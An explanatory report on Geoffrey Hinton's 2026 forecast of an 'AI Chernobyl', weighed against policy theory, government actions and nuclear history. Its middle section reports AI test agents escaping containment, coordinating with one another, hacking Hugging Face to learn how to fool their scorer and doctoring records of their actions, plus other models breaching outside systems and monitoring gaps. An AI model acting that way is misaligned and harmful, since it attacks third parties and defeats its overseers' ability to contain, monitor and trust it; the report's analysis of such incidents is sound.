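# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that it may take an AI Chernobyl to make governments act

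## What Hinton said and what his argument claims

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist and one of the founders of modern artificial intelligence. At the University of Toronto he pioneered neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units. That work won him the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. As CBS News explained in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, it includes a method he proposed in 1986 for predicting the next word in a sequence, the idea behind today's chatbots. He joined Google in 2013 and left ten years later to campaign about the dangers of AI. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes his career in more detail.

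In November 2026, in interviews with the Guardian and Channel 4 News, Hinton warned that AI will soon have its Chernobyl, a reference to the 1986 reactor disaster in Soviet Ukraine. He suggested that such an event may be what makes political leaders take the technology's risks seriously. An AI Chernobyl, in his sense, is a large but recoverable incident involving AI, such as a long power failure or a week-long shutdown of a financial system.

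The argument combines a forecast with a theory about what makes governments act, and a reader can accept either without the other. It will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right. The theory is much older than AI and can be checked against seven decades of nuclear accidents and near misses (events that could have become disasters but did not).

### The two interviews

The Guardian published its interview on 3 November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes Hinton's central prediction: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Hinton added that such an event "may be enough to make people really pay attention".

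Hinton has in mind an attack on infrastructure. In one version, an AI-powered attack on power generation "causes a massive brownout" (strictly, a drop in a grid's voltage, short of a full blackout). Accounts of the interview differ on how the power failure relates to the financial one. Landymore describes a power failure that takes down the financial system, or the grids themselves, for an extended period. In *AI-godfather slår alarm*, a Danish newspaper report by Madsen (2026), either the power goes off or the banks stop working for a week. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 also treats the two as alternatives in *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026).

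The accounts differ more over who carries out the attack. In the Chinese account, hackers use AI as a tool, and the account expressly sets aside the film plot in which machines rebel. Landymore allows for both hackers and AI systems acting on their own. The difference would matter a good deal to how a government responded. If hackers took down the power grid, the government could treat the attack as a crime or as the work of a hostile state. If an AI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools) did it without instructions, the company that built the agent would be the obvious party to regulate.

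Hinton said of the event he imagines that "we could recover from it" and that it would make governments "sit up and take notice". Recovery is plausible for incidents of this size. The North American blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people, and most had power again within about two days. In March 1933 President Roosevelt shut every bank in the United States for a week, and the banks then began to reopen. But neither case involved an attacker who was still active in the control systems, which could extend recovery from days to weeks.

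The word "them" needs a gloss too. Hinton specified "world leaders other than Trump".

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Hinton compared the break-in to a smaller nuclear accident than Chernobyl, the one at the American plant Three Mile Island in 1979. By his comparison, AI has already had its serious warning, and the disaster is still to come.

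*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), published by Channel 4 News on 20 November, draws on a conversation with Hinton earlier that week. Kennedy also asked whether AI might one day exterminate humanity, and Hinton saw "a significant chance of that". He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it but were putting in nowhere near enough effort. He gave the AI company Anthropic credit for warning about its own technology, but he was not convinced by its argument for pressing on in case China gets there first. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow everything down. The political effect of a blackout interests him so much because, if extinction is possible, an accident that societies survive and learn from is far from the worst outcome.

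### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the scale between them

Hinton's comparison relies on the difference between two reactor accidents, and that takes a little physics.

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction, producing heat that boils water into steam to drive a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. The core still produces heat after that, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power immediately after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent after an hour, and about half of 1 per cent after a day. A large reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so after a day its decay heat is still about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes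 of water an hour. Pumps therefore have to keep water flowing through the core long after shutdown, and most pumps need electricity.

If the cooling fails, the water boils off and exposes the fuel. At around 1,200°C, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the uranium react fast with steam, producing more heat as well as hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel itself melts, which is called a meltdown. A meltdown doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. That depends on whether the steel vessel around the core and the concrete building around the vessel hold. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, and the building contained most of the radioactive material. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the power of a running reactor surged out of control, and explosions tore the reactor open.

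The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) ranks such events by severity from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990, so the ratings of earlier accidents are retrospective. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider radiation doses and releases, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, even if nobody was harmed. Chernobyl is rated 7. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because of the severe damage to its core, since little radiation escaped.

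That last detail fits Hinton's analogy fairly well, because the Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him as a sign of what such systems might do. The analogy is loose in other respects. Nobody has compared the break-in with a hypothetical blackout on a scale like the one INES provides for reactor accidents, and "AI's Three Mile Island" is Hinton's own judgement of how bad it was.

### What he wants from governments

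Hinton's demands are more definite than his forecast. 凤凰网 lists several from the Guardian interview, including mandatory safety tests for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), evaluation by independent third parties, and common safety standards across countries. Madsen reports the same demands more briefly, as much stricter safety requirements with independent checks before companies release their most advanced systems.

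Hinton had set out the model for this a month earlier, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that he wants AI to go through an approval process like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He told the host, Nayeema Raza, that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost on the order of a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that much. The exchange appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). At present, companies tend to release a model and deal with its faults as they appear. Under Hinton's scheme, the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough before the public gets it.

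According to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a long Chinese account of the same podcast, Hinton had come across this approach at a closed briefing for US senators. The briefing left him slightly more hopeful, though he said that senators who attend such a meeting already worry about AI and do not represent Congress as a whole. He also rejected the idea of stopping AI, because its uses are too valuable and too much money is behind it. Regulation, he said, should work more like a steering wheel than a brake. Approval on the drug model would still slow AI development a fair amount. Later in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

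Drug law covers testing as well as release. An American company must submit its plans to the FDA, which can block them, before it gives a new drug to the first human volunteer. The testing stage matters for AI too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that applies only at release would have missed them. Hinton told Raza that a model sitting in a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when a company runs it to test it. Copying drug law faithfully for AI would send regulators into the laboratories well before launch, which is a much bigger demand than a certificate at the end.

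In 凤凰网's translation, Hinton guesses that things will be far worse within a year or two. 虎嗅网 takes him to mean that only a year or two remains to prepare rules, tests and containment. If that reading is right, the period ends between October 2027 and October 2028. An AI Chernobyl in December 2027 would then leave governments at most ten months, and possibly no time at all, so waiting for a disaster is a poor plan even by Hinton's own estimate.

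### "May be enough" is weaker than "only a disaster will do"

Hinton said that a Chernobyl "may be enough", but people easily hear a stronger claim. TechRadar, in *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*, summed up the interview as a warning that it may take a serious incident before AI gets proper regulation, which turns the disaster into a precondition.

Hinton's remark amounts to saying that governments are reasonably likely to act effectively after an AI disaster. "Only a disaster will do" means that there is almost no chance they will do so without one. Either claim could be true and the other false, since governments might regulate after hearings and lobbying without a catastrophe, or fail to act even after one.

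Historical cases therefore bear differently on the two claims. A single treaty that governments signed without a disaster to push them is a counterexample to "only a disaster will do", but it doesn't contradict Hinton's statement that it may take one. A disaster that changed nothing is evidence against Hinton, but because he said "may", refuting him would take a record in which large accidents rarely led governments to act.

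Hinton's behaviour also suggests that he does not believe the stronger version. Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 he briefed senators, argued for an approval system and signed an international appeal. Someone who thought persuasion was hopeless would be unlikely to do this, unless he was preparing proposals for use after a disaster.

The head of one leading AI company does seem to hold the stronger view, if Stuart Russell's account is accurate. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a summit in New Delhi that the heads of the leading AI companies admit in private that they wish they could stop, as reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. One of them had told him that the outlook was so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to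 regulate. Unlike Hinton, the executive didn't qualify the claim with "may". And if a disaster is the *best* case, every future without one must be worse, presumably because nobody regulates in time. NDTV's opening goes further and credits Russell himself with the view that nothing else could jolt world leaders into action, but in the quoted remarks Russell attributes that view to the executive.

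All of this rests on Russell's account alone. He named nobody, the conversation was private, and the anecdote suits his case for regulation, which he has campaigned for over many years. Still, the story is not implausible. In February 2026 Russell said he believed that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do it unilaterally, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Someone in that position might well hope for an outside shock that stops every company at once. But this is also Russell's testimony, so it helps explain the story without corroborating it.

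### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have terms for what Hinton is describing, and they have mostly been more cautious than he is about how far a disaster can push governments to act.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon separated three things that usually develop independently in a government: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have been working on (often for years), and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is the limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that change can pass. The window closes when attention moves to something else, officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or the people who cared leave their posts.

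A disaster can suddenly make a problem impossible to ignore, but the proposal for dealing with it has to come from somewhere else. Kingdon also thought that a crisis seldom moves a subject to the top of the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already had or be followed by similar events.

Thomas Birkland studied the crises themselves in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Birkland's narrower definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time, so that officials get no head start in deciding how to present it.

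The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* shows how a disaster can make a government act. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing since the 1970s over who should pay for oil spills, without passing a comprehensive law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, seventeen months after the wreck. The spill ended the deadlock, and Congress could act quickly because the drafts and the arguments already existed.

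A blackout easily fits most of Birkland's definition, but AI's role in it might not be obvious. People would notice the blackout at once, while investigators might take weeks or months to establish that an AI model contributed to it. By then, other people would have competing explanations. Reactor accidents rarely have this problem, and at Chernobyl it was clear that nuclear power was involved.

### The four claims

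For a disaster to bring about the regulation that Hinton wants, in the way he describes, four things have to be true:

1. An AI Chernobyl will happen by the end of 2027.
2. Smaller warnings are not enough to make governments act.
3. A large disaster would be enough.
4. The action that follows would be of the right kind.

Hinton stated the date without qualification and hedged the claim that a disaster would be enough. He did not state the other two claims, but the argument depends on them.

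Hinton's timing comes from his view of how fast AI is improving, not from the nuclear precedent. Seven years separated Three Mile Island from Chernobyl, while he allows about a year and a half between the Hugging Face break-in and the disaster he forecasts. The forecast may also be hard to score, because he did not say how much of the work the AI has to do. If hackers brought down a regional grid at the end of 2027 and an AI model had written some of their code, it would be unclear whether that counted.

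Hinton's comparison implies that smaller warnings are not enough, because if AI's Three Mile Island had been sufficient, there would be no need to talk about its Chernobyl. He does give a reason why companies will not correct themselves. According to Madsen's report, he told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI understand the risks but do not care, because they would rather make money. That leaves governments, and their response to the Hugging Face break-in is the most direct evidence on whether a warning shot (an AI incident that shows a danger clearly while leaving time to respond) can make them act. Cold War governments faced comparable tests with nuclear weapons and reactors.

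Hinton excludes Trump from his claim that a large disaster would be enough to make governments act. This is a big exception because Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman all run American companies, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so any incident that meets the forecast will fall within it. If Hinton is right about Trump, the disaster would impress nearly every leader except the one with the most direct authority over those companies. Other governments could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and Congress could pass laws, though a president can veto them.

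The interviews spend the least time on whether governments would take the right kind of action, and this may be the weakest part of the argument. After hackers black out a region, the obvious laws would protect the grid, back up the banks and punish the hackers. These laws might be sensible, but they wouldn't require a company to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. For a blackout to lead to an AI regulator modeled on the FDA, somebody would need to have drafted the bill already, and investigators would need to find that the model was at fault, not only the utility's poor passwords.

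## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what governments did next

Hinton thinks the Hugging Face break-in was AI's Three Mile Island. If he is right, the official reaction is a test of whether a warning smaller than Chernobyl can make governments act. By early December 2026, they had acted a little. A federal agency was investigating, California had sued OpenAI, and six companies had made promises to the White House, but neither Congress nor the European Union had passed a binding law in response.

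### What happened in July

AI companies test whether their models can hack so they know what safeguards the models need. In July 2026 OpenAI was running one of these tests, called ExploitGym. Each task gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness, and the agent has to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. It intended them to work alone and without internet access. Many were given one of the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution.

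Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

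METR concludes that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. They had no need to steal answers, because within hours of finding each other they could produce the flag for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check *how* an agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, and the company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of 26 August, that none of this improved the agents' scores. A few agents declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

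OpenAI did not know this was happening. One of its internal teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not recognise the significance of this, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It went public on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported the matter to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe, according to the technical report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. Its staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

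OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, but it had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that this sort of failure is typical of organisations heading for an accident. They compare AI companies with the operators of Three Mile Island, NASA before the *Challenger* explosion, and Boeing. In each case somebody inside had the relevant information, but it did not reach or did not persuade the people who could have acted on it. The late-May sighting fits that pattern closely. It supports Hinton's comparison more strongly than the damage does, which was small. The agents reached five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt.

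OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and reacted faster than any government. It paused a type of training on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also chose its own investigators. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its wording and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

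### Similar incidents at other companies

Other developers soon reported their own cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the targets were real. Meta confirmed a case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The Decoder noted that METR had already documented dozens of lesser episodes across the industry before this.

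So the break-in confirmed an existing worry, and similar events followed it. Either would have been enough to meet Kingdon's condition. If the break-in led to little regulation, that can't be because it looked like a fluke.

### The rules that already existed

Some binding rules on frontier models were in place before July, and legislators had passed them without waiting for a catastrophe. That counts against the strong claim that only a disaster will make governments act, but the rules were poorly suited to this incident.

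The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models, order a company to fix problems, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains.

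However, the Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model in Europe. The break-in therefore fell into what the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, calls a gray zone. The unit responsible for enforcement is also small. The Next Web put its staff at 36, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new starting dates for the high-risk rules.

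California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Whether the break-in was such an incident is debatable. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents worked on doctoring the records of their own actions, so a prosecutor could argue that the break-in qualifies on this ground.

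SB 53's future has been in some doubt from the start, though it has so far survived two federal efforts against state AI laws. In late 2025 Congress considered using a defence bill to override these laws, and 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress dropped the idea, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

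China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. These are closer in form to the drug-style approval Hinton wants than anything in the West, but they deal largely with the content of chatbots' answers, and an internal hacking test would not trigger them.

The United States had no federal statute, but in June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that provides for a government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days for the review. Trump put off signing after the industry objected, and the final version allows 30. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't impose duties on companies without the support of a statute. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which suggests that they didn't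 expect it to hurt them much. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to show the public how the reviews would work.

The order is evidence that governments sometimes act on AI without a disaster. The president took this small step even though he was hostile to regulation and there had been no accident. The order came about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and seven weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

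### What governments did between July and December

The table lists the main government actions and an earlier bill that was still pending. "Binding" means that someone has a legal duty to comply. The last column explains how each entry relates to the break-in and the incidents that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Status | Link with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bipartisan bill to require safety testing of AI models | Pending | None, it came first |
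| Summer | Kill-switch bill in the House of Representatives | Pending | Direct |
| 2 August | EU gains power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Binding | None, the EU set the date in 2024 |
| September | US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Voluntary | Possible |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | Possible |
| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Binding | Direct |
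| October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding | Direct, among other concerns |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | New Congress sits in January 2027 | Weak |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Pending | Direct |
| November | Trump and Xi agree on the need for "joint guardrails" | Voluntary, no published text | Unclear |
| 3 December | White House announces deadlines under the accord | Voluntary | Possible |

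The European rule is the only binding rule on models in the table, and it would have taken effect on the same day even if OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press described the break-in as a real-world example of the risks the Act was written for. The break-in may make officials more willing to use powers they would have had without it.

California's suit has the clearest connection to the break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and now calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).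 An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google lend some support to that defence, but they don't show that OpenAI took proper care.

Bonta is relying on California's law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, both of which long predate AI. The first allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI, although a court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The more serious threat is that a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. But the order would bind only one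 company, and it could be years away.

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and other users. Florida filed such a case in June, before the break-in, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. So state prosecutors were already scrutinizing the company, and the break-in gave California a new kind of case against it.

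The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it opened over the summer. The headline of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the subpoenas to those incidents, though the agency reportedly also wanted documents on privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but doesn't by itself make a model safer. Still, a federal agency in Trump's own administration is using legal force over AI safety incidents, so Hinton's exception for Trump seems a little too simple.

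Congress did less. Parekh, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted their testing bill in April, on the day of Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of other proposals. After the break-in, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill for a kill switch, which would let developers suspend or shut down a dangerous model, but he could not find enough support. The chairman of the responsible House committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027.

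It's not obvious that Lieu's bill would have helped. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment, and it began stopping them on the day the alarm went off, but in the preceding week it didn't know it needed to. A law requiring companies to monitor their internal tests would have addressed that problem much more directly. When legislators respond to an accident, as in this case, the most dramatic remedy may not address what went wrong.

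An AI company, Anthropic, had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In Kingdon's terms, there were plenty of proposals in the autumn of 2026 but too little political will.

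The White House preferred an agreement, and on 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary package of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

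The accord at first had no dates. On 3 December the White House added some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date breaks no law.

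These commitments match what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's monitoring had a gap and outsiders came in only afterwards. But this is weak evidence that the July events led to them, because almost any corporate safety agreement would include audits and internal controls. Barkett and colleagues would also doubt that the accord does much. They argue that a company can complete every safety procedure it has and still drift towards an accident, particularly if it writes the standards itself, and OpenAI already had safety staff and monitoring software in July.

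The break-in may also have prompted US talks with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel looks like a response to the break-in two months earlier, but the two countries had held official talks on AI as early as May 2024 and may simply have been resuming them. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America that did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

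The elections of 3 November may matter more than any of this. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and pro-safety groups did well. In its view, AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* lists the AI issues that candidates campaigned on as lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but not agents that attack other companies' servers. If a policy window opens in January, the break-in will be only one of the causes, and probably not the biggest.

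### Are governments being left behind?

Many observers think the response was weak. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded in late September, in Parekh's summary, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the people who make policy for it. Bills stall, governments forget their summits, and smaller countries wait for Washington and Beijing. The European Commission's president gathered her senior officials on 4 September to discuss AI, and the commissioners were still asking what they could do. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, VandeHei (2026) saw "no serious effort" by the White House, Congress or the companies to control the technology. In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, Rao (2026) found that the White House still showed little interest on 6 October.

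The Times and Axios pieces came out before the accord, the California suit and the elections, so they describe the low point, though VandeHei did notice that the politics were shifting fast. Two months, or even five, is very little time for a legislature. Even the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* took seventeen months, and seventeen months after the break-in would be December 2027. The lack of a statute so far is therefore only weak evidence that warnings fail. The fate of Lieu's bill is somewhat stronger evidence, because he could not interest his colleagues even while the incident was fresh.

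Scientists drew a more direct lesson from the break-in than governments did. The open letter that Hinton and his fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio signed on 13 October proposes that a global organisation decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities, and that it log each containment failure. In a Guardian interview published the same day, which Constantin reports, Hinton recalled that only a few years earlier the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other had sounded far-fetched. "And it's all happened," he added. The log seems more achievable than the containment rules, because a government can ask for reports without first settling what safe containment looks like. California's figures of 80 and 27 suggest how much a voluntary reporting system can leave out.

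Americans, at least, would support tougher rules. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys. One of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 32-country Ipsos survey found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous.

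The Pew Research Center had already found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and again in 2025, so it would be a mistake to credit the break-in with these numbers. Measuring its effect would require polls that asked the same question just before and just after July. The polls do show that a politician who wanted to regulate AI in the autumn of 2026 had little to fear from voters.

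### The November outages and the Binance theft

Two events that autumn looked more like the disaster Hinton has in mind than the break-in did. Between 11 and 17 November, a string of technology failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, and Fortune reported that it alarmed officials enough to bring in the White House situation room.

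The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages shared a cause or resulted from a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because models have been finding security flaws quickly, organisations are hurrying to patch them, and a hurried patch can itself break a system. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of patching. That outage involved no attack, and it's hard to see which company a regulator would go after. A week of disruption that people associate with AI, but that investigators attribute to faulty networks and rushed maintenance, gives a government very little reason to require licences for frontier models.

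In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is roughly four times the amount stolen from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025, which was the previous record. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

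The American authorities handled the theft as a crime by a hostile state. The FBI attributed it to a North Korean hacking group and said the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen money by 12 November, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The response was quick and fairly effective, but it had nothing to do with how companies build or test AI models. If hackers used AI to black out a region, as in one version of Hinton's forecast, governments could easily respond the same way.

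## Castle Bravo, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

The effects of early nuclear crises can be followed over years, while only a few months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in. In 1954 an American bomb test, Castle Bravo, went wrong and hurt several hundred people. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a war that could have killed many millions. Nine years of mostly fruitless talks followed the 1954 accident, but the missile crisis led to two agreements within ten months.

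### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 8 megatons, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The usual explanation is that the designers expected only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel to feed the reaction. The other kind, lithium-7, also broke apart when fast neutrons hit it, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

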